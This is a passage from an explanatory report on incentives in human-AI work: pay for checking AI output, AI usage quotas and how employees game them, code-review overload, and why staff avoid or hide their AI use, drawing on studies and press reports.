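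Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report that the flat bonus reduced accuracy and the targeted bonus raised it, and that chance can't explain either result. This looks overconfident, because each difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small is normally well within the range of chance. Even the 7.4-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI is uncertain by that standard.

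The flat bonus also encouraged people to game the scheme. Many participants chose to solve a photograph and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some must have worked it out themselves, since good answers to the same question agree, but a few admitted they had chosen to solve only for the bonus. An employer that paid claims reviewers for every file they marked as "independently reviewed" could expect the same behavior.

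This AI was also wrong much more often than the ones that cause the contracting paradox. So was the AI in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, where small stakes improved accuracy only among people who could consult it. In Yin and colleagues' model, the incentive to check is the reward multiplied by the error rate, so if an AI is wrong once in a hundred cases, the incentive would be about a hundredth of the reward.

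Paying people for accuracy does not always help them check an AI's work, even when the AI makes mistakes fairly often. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve raters' overall accuracy or reduce their reliance on wrong AI assistance, though it may have helped them with harder items. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier found that larger rewards reduce excessive reliance.

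### When a firm stops paying for care

An employer may decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm whose workers can do either careful or merely adequate work. The model assumes that AI makes both kinds easier but helps more with adequate work. For example, a chatbot can produce a passable report in a minute, but checking every figure still takes most of an afternoon.

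In an invented example, careful work always produces something worth 100, while adequate work does so 80% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. The firm sees the result but not the effort. It can withhold pay when the work fails but, as in Yin and colleagues' model, it can't fine the worker. He could be 28 better off elsewhere.

| Job | Average output | Average pay | Cost of the worker's effort | Worker's gain | Firm's profit |
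|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, without AI | 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Adequate, without AI | 80 | 38 | 10 | 28 | 42 |
| Careful, with AI | 100 | 70 | 18 | 52 | 30 |
| Adequate, with AI | 80 | 32 | 4 | 28 | 48 |

Without AI, the firm pays 50 for each success. The worker gains 30 from either careful work or adequate work (80% of 50, minus 10), so 50 is just enough to make him careful. With AI, the same pay would gain him 32 from careful work and 36 from adequate work. The firm would have to pay 70 to keep him careful, so it does better to ask for adequate work and lower the pay to 32.

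Both sides end up worse off than they were without AI. The worker's gain falls from 30 to 28 and the firm's profit from 50 to 48, even though AI made every kind of work easier. The firm could try to ban the tool, but at any given wage the worker is better off using it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the related point that a worker who can choose whether to use an AI never loses by having the option. That holds only while his job and pay stay the same, and Fahn and colleagues show that he can lose when the firm changes them.

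The damage may also spread from one firm to others. If jobs that require careful work become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, and workers have worse alternatives. Firms can then offer jobs that require only adequate work more cheaply. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that policies that improve workers' alternatives can make the economy more productive as well as help the workers.

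Their conclusion depends on AI helping adequate work more than careful work. They support this with studies in which AI raised the output of weaker writers and customer support staff the most. But a tool that traced every figure in a report to its source could make careful work easier too. In the example, if AI also cut the cost of careful work to 12, pay of 50 would be more than enough to keep the worker careful.

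### Leaving the decision with people

An employer can also influence effort by choosing who has the final say. In the model by Athey and colleagues, a person works harder when she has it, because any project she finds then replaces the AI's choice, which she likes less than her own. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing.

The next table extends the earlier example of this model to a case where the employer gains 1 from its own favourite project and 0.9 from hers.

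| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Her effort if she decides | Her effort if the AI decides | Employer's gain if she decides | Employer's gain if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The employer does better by leaving the decision with her until the AI becomes very reliable. Without an AI, she would work at full effort and the employer would gain 0.90, so in this example the employer has no reason to use an AI that finds the best project less than 90% of the time. That result is extreme because the cost function lets her reach certainty at a moderate cost. If her preferences were further from the employer's, as with the biased loan manager, the AI should take over the decision at a much lower level of reliability. Once the AI's chance of finding the best project is as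 high as the share of the value that the employer gets from her favourite, the employer should not give her the decision, however hard she would work.

Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices people dislike. If people respond strongly to the AI's quality, an employer might deliberately use one like this so that they work harder to avoid its choices. Sentinel cases also use bad outputs to keep people alert, but the employer knows which outputs are bad and can withdraw them.

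Giving an operator the final say may do little to maintain her effort if overriding the AI is a burden. If she needs a supervisor's signature to depart from the AI's answer, for example, she gains less from finding a better one and so has less reason to look for it.

### Whether people really check less

Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* similarly predicts that a better algorithm can lead to worse overall decisions because people stop paying attention. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters, chosen at random, an algorithm's recommendations.

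Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. Participants also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the value of their own judgment. A person can therefore trust an AI less than she should and still stop checking it.

Putting less effort into checking confident predictions may be sensible, since there are fewer mistakes to find. It does harm if the AI is confident and wrong, or if the employer is relying on a check that nobody carries out.

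Poor results from people working with AI may have causes other than a lack of effort. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Moehring and others in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone beat roughly three-quarters of them. They took its predictions into account but overlooked that it was often judging the same evidence they were. Paying them to examine the scan more closely would not correct that mistake.

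Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases where the AI is confident. Knowledge at Wharton similarly recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the simple model of pay for accuracy, suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and all its mistakes fall in a tenth of the cases, which everybody can identify in advance. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 per right answer is enough to keep effort at 0.5. If operators check only those cases, they still catch 5 mistakes per 1,000 cases, and the employer pays them 475 instead of 49,750.

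The saving depends on knowing where the mistakes are, but Knowledge at Wharton also observes that modern AI tools tend to fail rarely but unpredictably. If one in five mistakes falls among the cases the employer has automated, no operator will see those mistakes, however well the employer pays for checking the rest.

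## Targets for AI use and how staff game them

Employers can count how often staff use an AI system even when they cannot tell how well staff use it. Some firms have set a *usage target*, a required or rewarded amount of AI use, such as 200 queries a month. Staff can meet such a target by *gaming* it, or raising the measured number without doing what the employer wanted it to track.

### Why firms count use

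The value of a single use of an AI tool is hard to measure. If a salesperson asks an AI assistant about a hospital before she visits it and then makes a sale, nobody knows whether she would have made the sale anyway. But her questions are easy to count because the software logs each one. AI providers also increasingly charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model processes, so the bill shows how much each employee used.

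Employers also have a reason to push staff to start using AI. Learning a new tool takes time now, while the benefit comes later, if at all. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Less Is More* that some staff also fear that showing what AI can do will put their own jobs at risk.

But token counts can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, which had set no usage target. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, she made only about 10% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that at the 10th.

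Some of that extra use may have been valuable. Technical staff said in 89% of their evaluations of the company's two coding agents that they had used the agent for something other than coding, such as research or planning. A token count doesn't show whether the agent helped with a useful investigation or spent an hour producing nothing usable.

Rewarding the count makes it even less reliable. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in 1991, in their work on employees with several tasks. Rewarding a task that is easy to measure increases effort on that task but draws effort away from the others. Suppose a salesperson will work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between visiting customers and querying an AI assistant. Even a tiny bonus for each query gives her a reason to spend all 40 hours on queries. To keep her doing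 both, her employer has to make an hour of each equally rewarding. If it can't measure how well she looks after customers, it may do better to pay her a fixed salary with no bonuses.

Most salespeople earn commission, which gives them a reason to keep visiting customers. But a good AI query requires some thought about what they need to know, and a target that counts queries rewards them only for the number they send.

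### A target of 200 queries a month

Gong and colleagues studied a Chinese medical-device company that introduced an AI assistant on 1 March 2025. The assistant could search the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. About 5,000 sales, research, support and administrative staff had access to it. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had asked it a question.

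On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered everyone with access to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target would receive a formal warning the first time and a fine of RMB 200 if they missed it repeatedly. The share of employees who had tried the assistant reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. About two in five had still never used it, despite the threat of a fine.

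The researchers could read the text and time of every query. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Early in the month, each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but the last few days accounted for 7–8% each. Employees who used the assistant only when it helped them would have no reason to stop at 200 or to use it most just before the deadline.

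Under this target, 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee that month. An AI model classified each query as related to work or not, and its labels closely matched those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000. The examples in the model's instructions include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

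The true extent of gaming could be higher, because the 31% would not include an old query with one word changed, or a textbook question about medical devices from an employee who did not care about the answer. Some repeated queries may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. However, repeats clustered near the deadline and became less common when the firm lowered the target, even though the assistant had not changed.

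The size of the fine helps to explain this behavior. It was about 2% of average monthly pay, or roughly three and a half hours' work. Suppose an employee has 70 real questions a month and needs another 130. Pasting them in at ten seconds each would take her 22 minutes, far less than the hours of work the fine represents. Thinking of new questions at two minutes each would take more than four hours, so she might as well pay the fine.

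### What happened when the firm halved the target

In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target from 200 to 100 because branches had complained that meeting it took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were asking. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches waited for clearer instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched immediately, 8 more switched by December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

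Because of this confusion, Gong and colleagues could compare, for each month, how employees' behavior had changed in branches that had switched and in those that had not. The next table shows behavior under each target before adjusting for changes in the branches that had not switched.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
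| Active users who exceeded the target by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The lower target reduced the average employee's use by 29 queries a month, or 30%, after allowing for changes over time and differences between employees. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of those 29. Other work-related queries fell by about 3, which could easily be due to chance. The number of queries with the top score for relevance to the employee's own work rose by 11.5.

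The average combines two groups that responded differently. Employees who had submitted close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old target cut their use by about 59 queries a month, about 20 of them work-related. Everyone else submitted about as many queries as before, but 13 fewer were repeated or off-task and 14 more were work-related. The old target may therefore have sustained some useful work among the employees who met it, unless those 20 queries were filler that looked like work. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to follow its own trend, the average fall in work-related queries grew from 3 to 9, and repeated or off-task queries made up 73% of the total fall instead of 90%.

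Monthly sales rose by 7% (plausible range about 1% to 15%) among sales staff, the only employees whose individual output the researchers could observe. The data cover more than 500 salespeople in eight branches. The estimate changed little when Gong and colleagues left out one branch at a time, excluded the month of the switch or used a statistical method designed for changes that happen at different times. When they reshuffled the switching dates among the branches 1,000 times, the resulting increases were rarely as large as the real one.

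Even so, it is hard to explain how the lower target could have raised sales by this much. Sales staff submitted about 30 fewer queries a month. At two minutes each, that would have saved them an hour, or about 0.6% of their working time. Gong and colleagues also found that sales were about 0.025% lower for each additional repeated or off-task query. At that rate, the 28 such queries that staff stopped submitting would account for a gain of 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The rush before the deadline may have done more harm than the same hours lost at other times, if it kept salespeople away from customers at an important time of the month.

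The branches may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, since nobody had assigned them at random. A branch with attentive managers might pass on the memo promptly and also sell more. Sales had followed similar trends before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. These checks make such differences a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out that a branch made another change at the same time. The evidence that the lower target reduced gaming is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it raised sales by 7%.

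### Rankings, promotions and a shared bonus

Technology companies have seen similar behavior without a fixed quota. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and staff could see their token consumption on internal rankings, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some gave AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, a practice known as *tokenmaxxing*. Amazon officially said the figures did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said, "Managers are looking at it." Employees who believe their managers are looking have a reason to inflate their totals, whatever the policy is.

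After the Financial Times reported the practice in May 2026, Amazon took the rankings offline. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Irish Times. Amazon described one of the rankings, KiroRank, as an informal tracker that a group of employees had built, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). The company replaced it with a measure of AI-assisted code that ships, the Miami Herald reports. An agent that produces nothing can't raise this number, but a developer might raise it by releasing code that nobody needs.

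At Meta, too, an employee created the ranking independently. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not appear among the top 250 users. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that heavy users earned digital badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard". Such rewards cost the company almost nothing, but the tokens used to win them can be expensive. A ranking also has no natural stopping point, unlike a quota. An employee who has to make 200 queries can stop after reaching that number, but one who wants to stay in first place has to keep ahead of everyone else.

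The ranking came down after the press reported on it, but Meta continued to consider AI use in performance reviews until September 2026, when it told engineers it would stop judging them by token counts or adoption dashboards, according to Gizmodo. By then, about two dozen employees had sued the company. They claim that its May layoffs penalized people on medical or parental leave, who could not build up usage, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026). Meta denies the claims. Whatever role the figures played in the layoffs, an engineer on leave for four months of a six-month review period will probably use about a third of her usual tokens, however well she works when she is there.

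The Irish Times reports that by February 2026 the consultancy Accenture was considering senior staff's use of its AI tools when deciding promotions. A promotion can be worth far more than RMB 200, so an ambitious manager could justify spending many more hours on pointless queries. But her boss also knows something about her work, and may notice if all her AI use produces little.

The law firm Shoosmiths instead offered its staff a shared bonus of £1 million if they collectively submitted a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot in the year to March. The 1,200 staff reached the target four months early. An equal split would have given each of them about £830, but each prompt counted for only a millionth of the target. One person therefore had little to gain financially from submitting a hundred pointless prompts, though colleagues could still encourage each other to do so.

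Shoosmiths' chief executive, David Jackson, told the newspaper that the firm was "less concerned about what they did with it" in the first year. For the second year, it tied the bonus to qualifications in a training scheme. A million prompts was a reasonable target if the firm only wanted people to try Copilot, but the number of prompts is little evidence that they worked better afterwards.

The press reports about Amazon and Meta show that some employees inflated their usage, but not how many did. Agarwal and colleagues call the evidence from such reports anecdotal. The Chinese company's query logs give a better estimate, although they cover only one firm, where staff faced a fine.

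### When colleagues do the extra work

A pointless query mostly wastes the employee's own time and her employer's money. An employer could avoid this by setting a target for finished work instead, but colleagues may then have to check the extra output.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before the company accepts it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

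| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found little sign that developers gamed this target by splitting one change into several small ones. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Output also rose mainly after each developer started using AI, rather than when the company announced the target. These checks suggest that developers produced more code, but don't establish how useful it was.

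The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those changes may have needed no comment, but a code reviewer with a long queue, like the insurer's claims reviewer, saves time by approving.

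The company's target did not measure any of this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. Their study also can't separate the effect of the target from that of AI. Developers with unlimited access to coding tools might have overwhelmed their reviewers even without a target.

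Using AI to review the changes may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, did not find support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more changes. Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

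In a survey that Harvard Business Review published in September 2025, 40% of 1,150 American desk workers said they had received "workslop" in the previous month, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Workslop is AI-generated work, such as memos, reports and emails, that looks polished but lacks substance. Respondents reported spending an average of almost two hours on each instance. Among those who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending poor AI-generated content themselves.

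Stanford University researchers carried out the survey with BetterUp, a coaching company with a commercial interest in the problem. BetterUp presents the findings alongside an advertisement for its platform, which it says can turn investment in AI into better performance. Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced a document and remember how long they had spent on it. People sent each other bad reports before chatbots existed, and the survey can't show how many of the documents would have been just as bad without AI.

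JetBrains, which sells AI tools and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the burden, found a similar one in its own survey. Of the 299 employees who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and respondents estimated that this took up an average of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads, 73% had handled such material, compared with 50% of other staff. This survey also relied on people's suspicions and memories, but JetBrains had no usage target, so the burden can arise without one.

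A sender can make skipping a check look responsible by asking the recipient to do it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) describes employees who receive AI-generated documents with a note asking them to verify the content. "It's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME", one respondent complained. Only 1.4% of respondents mentioned such notes, but 18.9% described AI use shifting work to the recipient in some way. A usage target can reward this behavior because the sender gets credit for using AI, even if a colleague has to spend an hour checking the result without credit.

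### The case for setting a target anyway

The best argument for a usage target is that staff at the Chinese company started using its assistant after the company introduced one, with 31.2% trying it for the first time in April alone. Some of them might have tried it anyway, and Gong and colleagues couldn't compare branches with and without a target because the company introduced it everywhere on the same day. But use rose suddenly after a month of being low, so the target was probably responsible for much of the increase.

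Starting to use AI can also matter more than the early results suggest. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so part of the later gain may reflect who used them most rather than experience. But if experience does account for much of the gain, an employee who gives up on a tool after a week will miss most of the benefit, and a temporary push to use it could help her as well as her employer.

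That argument supports a target high enough to get people started, which could be far below 200 queries a month. In branches that lowered the target to 100, the number of first-time users even rose briefly. Perhaps some employees who had thought 200 impossible decided 100 was worth trying. Nobody has tested whether 20 would work as well, and Gong and colleagues say their results don't identify the best level.

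A firm can also remove a target once it has served its purpose. IBM once required each employee to do 40 hours of training a year, when the average was 31. The average has since risen to 87 and the company has dropped the target, according to The Irish Times. Staff can easily inflate training hours too, but even a course they take reluctantly can be useful to them, unlike asking an AI tool the same question twice.

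Firms could instead reward results and track the cost of AI separately. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulated both policies by telling some AI agents to use as many tokens as possible and others to get correct results at the lowest cost. The second group used far fewer resources and did slightly better. But the agents were following instructions, so the simulation can't show how employees would respond to a reward. The tasks also had verifiable results, and firms often count AI use because they lack such results.

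The asset manager AllianceBernstein asks its staff how often they challenged or overrode the AI, and how often they were right. If it counted only the overrides, an employee could raise her total by rejecting good recommendations. Asking whether she was right removes that incentive, provided someone else checks her answer.

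## Why staff abandon AI tools or hide their use

If usage records show that an employee never opens the company's AI tool, she may be working without AI or doing half her work with a banned chatbot. Another employee may have tried the tool and given up, while another may open it every day but ignore its output. These behaviors have different causes, so the same remedy is unlikely to work for all of them.

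| Behavior | Use of the approved tool | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never starting | none | she hasn't heard of it, or expects little help from it |
| Stopping | some, then none | it took more time than it saved, or she saw it make mistakes |
| Using it only in name | regular | a target or a fee rewards use |
| Using an unapproved tool in secret | little or none | the approved tool is weak, slow to obtain or keeps a record |

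The first three are forms of *avoidance*. The last employee avoids her employer's tool but not AI.

### When consulting a tool does not pay

The override threshold applies once an operator has a recommendation, but in many jobs she can choose whether to ask for one. She benefits from consulting the tool when making fewer errors is worth more to her than the time spent consulting it plus the extra blame she can expect for rejecting correct advice.

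Suppose a claims reviewer gets 5% of her cases wrong, and an AI tool would reduce this to 3%. If each error means a loss of 100 units to her, the tool saves her an average of 2 units per case. Using it takes time she values at 1 unit per case. There is also a 1% chance per case that she will reject correct advice and receive extra blame, equivalent to a loss of 150 units, because the tool kept a record of it. This adds an average loss of 1.5 units. Her total expected loss from using the tool is 2.5 units per case, which is more than the 2 it saves her, so she avoids it even though it would prevent two fifths of her errors.

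Her employer loses 300 from each error. It would gain 6 per case in return for time worth 1, but only she would get the extra blame.

She could avoid the blame by accepting everything the tool recommends. But if the tool alone is wrong in 4% of cases, her errors would fall only from 5% to 4%, and the gain of 1 would only make up for her time.

Making the tool twice as fast would reduce the burden of using it to 2, the same as the gain. Removing the extra blame would reduce it to 1, and she would start using the tool. If she had to fill in a form that takes effort worth 8 for each override, and she overrode the tool in 5% of cases, the form would add 0.4 to the average burden of consulting it. Staff may stop opening a tool if their employer makes overriding it laborious to get them to follow it.

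### Doctors who would rather not ask

*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models a doctor who is choosing between a standard and a non-standard treatment and must decide whether to consult an AI system and, if she does, whether to follow it. She may earn a fee for using it. Consulting the AI also changes her liability if she gives the non-standard treatment and it harms the patient. She is more liable than she would have been without the AI if it advised against that treatment, and less liable if it supported her decision.

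Dai and Singh find that a doctor may consult the AI when she is confident and skip it when she is unsure, the reverse of what we might expect. In an invented example, she believes that a patient needs the non-standard treatment and will give it whatever the AI recommends. The fee is worth 1 to her. If the patient comes to harm, her liability would be 40 lower if the AI had recommended the treatment and 40 higher if it had recommended against it.

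| How sure she is | How often the AI is right | Expected extra liability | Does she use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0.8 | yes |
| 90% | 70% | 1.6 | no |
| 95% | 90% | 1.6 | no |

In the first row, she is wrong about 5% of such patients. The AI objects in 70% of those cases and supports her in the other 30%, so her expected extra liability is 0.05 × (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40), or 0.8. She consults the AI, collects the fee and ignores the answer. In the second row, she is less sure of herself and therefore more likely to end up in court with the AI's objection on file, so she doesn't consult it. In the third row, a better AI can put her off because it is more likely to have objected when she was wrong.

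A doctor may also avoid the AI when its answer would have been useful. Dai and Singh find that if the non-standard treatment brings in little extra revenue, she gives some patients the standard one without consulting the AI, so it can't recommend otherwise. If the non-standard treatment brings in a lot, she worries less about liability and gives it to some patients without consulting the AI.

Empty use depends on the fee a doctor receives for using the AI. In Dai and Singh's *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), if the fee is worth less to her than the cost of using the AI, she consults it only for patients in a middle range, where she is unsure, and always follows its advice. Dai and Singh also consider an insurer that pays only when the doctor follows the advice. This reduces empty use, but it also gives her a reason to follow advice she doubts.

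The paper then considers a different legal rule, under which a doctor is liable for harm only if she departed from the AI's advice. Doctors would consult the AI more for some patients and less for others, and neither rule is better for everyone.

These results are theoretical, and the evidence that doctors think this way is limited. Mock jurors do judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something that an AI found. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. One worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation could affect liability. But all ten worried that doctors would rely on AI too much, which could itself be negligent. None of these studies measured how often a doctor avoids opening a tool for legal reasons.

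### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Using AI can also harm an employee's reputation, even if nothing goes wrong. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and others did. Observers judged AI users more harshly than people who had help from a colleague or other software, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users, according to the researchers' 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*.

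People who use AI can be judged less competent even when their work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people criticized using AI for social tasks much more than using it for practical ones such as writing code. The engineers' ratings suggest that people who use AI for code still face some penalty, at least when other engineers judge them.

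These experiments show what people think of AI users, but not whether workers change their behavior as a result. To test this, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online labor market. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories for $10. After choosing a category, a worker saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any of the workers alone.

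An HR specialist then scored the workers, and the firm invited about 30% of them back at double the pay. Almog told one group that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
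| Right answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers in the visible group rejected more of the AI's answers, and their accuracy fell by about as much as if they had picked the extra rejections at random. They did so even though they all knew that the specialist was supposed to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task, again with the AI's help. Some also heard that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but this made no difference.

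Their fear seems to have been justified. Almog asked 93 of the returning workers to score one another's profiles, and based part of their pay on how well the worker they were matched with did next. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, while an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more of the AI's answers therefore lowered the score slightly more than getting one image wrong.

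In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects a penalty of 0.36 for switching, she switches only when she is less than 49% sure. A worker who is 60% sure would then keep her own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right.

The workers in Almog's experiment always saw the AI's answer, so the experiment measured whether they followed advice rather than whether they asked for it. But it does show that making people's use of AI visible to others can have opposite effects. An operator has a reason to accept too much advice when a lawyer or manager might see that she rejected correct advice. Almog's workers knew that somebody would see how often they accepted advice, and they accepted too little. Companies that rank staff by their AI use encourage them to use AI more than they need to.

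An employee can avoid the penalty by not using AI or by not telling anyone about it. Fuqua reports that the penalty can lead people to hide their use, and an employer that sees only the finished work would have no way of knowing they had used AI.

### Why a faster worker might keep quiet

An employee may also hide AI use because she fears being given more work. In the *ratchet effect*, an employer raises a target after seeing what staff can do, which gives staff a reason to do less or to hide how easily they did the work.

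Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a week and each takes four hours. With AI, each takes three. If she keeps this to herself, she saves 10 hours a week. If she tells her manager, who raises her quota to 13 reports, she saves only one. If the tool took 20 hours to learn, she would recover that time in two weeks by using it secretly, but in 20 weeks by using it openly. The higher quota also creates a risk, because 13 reports would take her 52 hours in a week when the tool wasn't working.

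Her job may be at risk too. If four analysts each save a quarter of their time, three could do the work of all four, and none of the four can be sure of keeping their job.

Employers do raise their expectations. One software company, for example, told its engineers to double their productivity. Their output roughly doubled, so the demand doesn't seem to have made them hold back much.

Almog cites Cullen, Li and Li (2025) on workers' fear that using AI will reveal how they compare with it or help train their replacement. He fixed the number of second jobs in advance to keep this fear out of his experiment, so his results are evidence about reputation rather than that fear.

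Surveys provide more direct evidence, but it is weak. In a 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, 29% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their employer's AI strategy. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 30% of these employees, or about 9% of everyone surveyed, said they were afraid that AI would take their job. According to ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts*, 20% of those who admitted sabotage complained that AI added to their workload, but they may have meant the time spent correcting its mistakes.

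Openly refusing to use AI can also put an employee's job at risk. In the same survey, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who could not or would not use it. An employee who fears both a higher quota and being laid off could use AI without admitting how much time it saves. If she finds the tool useless, she could open it often enough to look cooperative.

### A tool that judges did not need

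Some people avoid a tool because it doesn't help with their work. Pennsylvania introduced a risk assessment for criminal sentencing in July 2020, ten years after the state legislature ordered one. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges about it. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

The tool calculates a score from facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions. Earlier versions showed the risk to the judge, but the state's sentencing commission removed this information after critics argued that showing it would reinforce racial bias. The final version shows only "Additional Information" for defendants with a low or high score, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing.

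None of the judges wanted to change how often they ordered these reports. Nearly half did not find them useful, partly because in many counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Such a judge can expect to gain almost nothing from the tool, so looking for it wouldn't be worth even a few seconds.

Many of the people Pruss interviewed had never really started using the tool. Several asked her to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe their county used such a tool, telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

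Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. Some judges worried about bias or losing their discretion, but they usually mentioned this after saying that the tool was no use to them. A small majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the criminal justice system. One judge, a self-described "cheerleader" for such tools, preferred the more detailed assessment that the county already used.

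Only 17% of the judges Pruss contacted agreed to an interview, and Pruss has campaigned against this kind of technology. But judges interested in the tool were probably more likely to take part, and even they ignored it. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

A tool can fail in the same way if the operator can't act on its advice. In Virginia, a risk assessment identifies low-risk offenders who might not need to go to prison. *Judging Risk* found that 58% of these offenders did not receive an alternative sentence, and a large majority of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, such as treatment programs.

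### Why people stop

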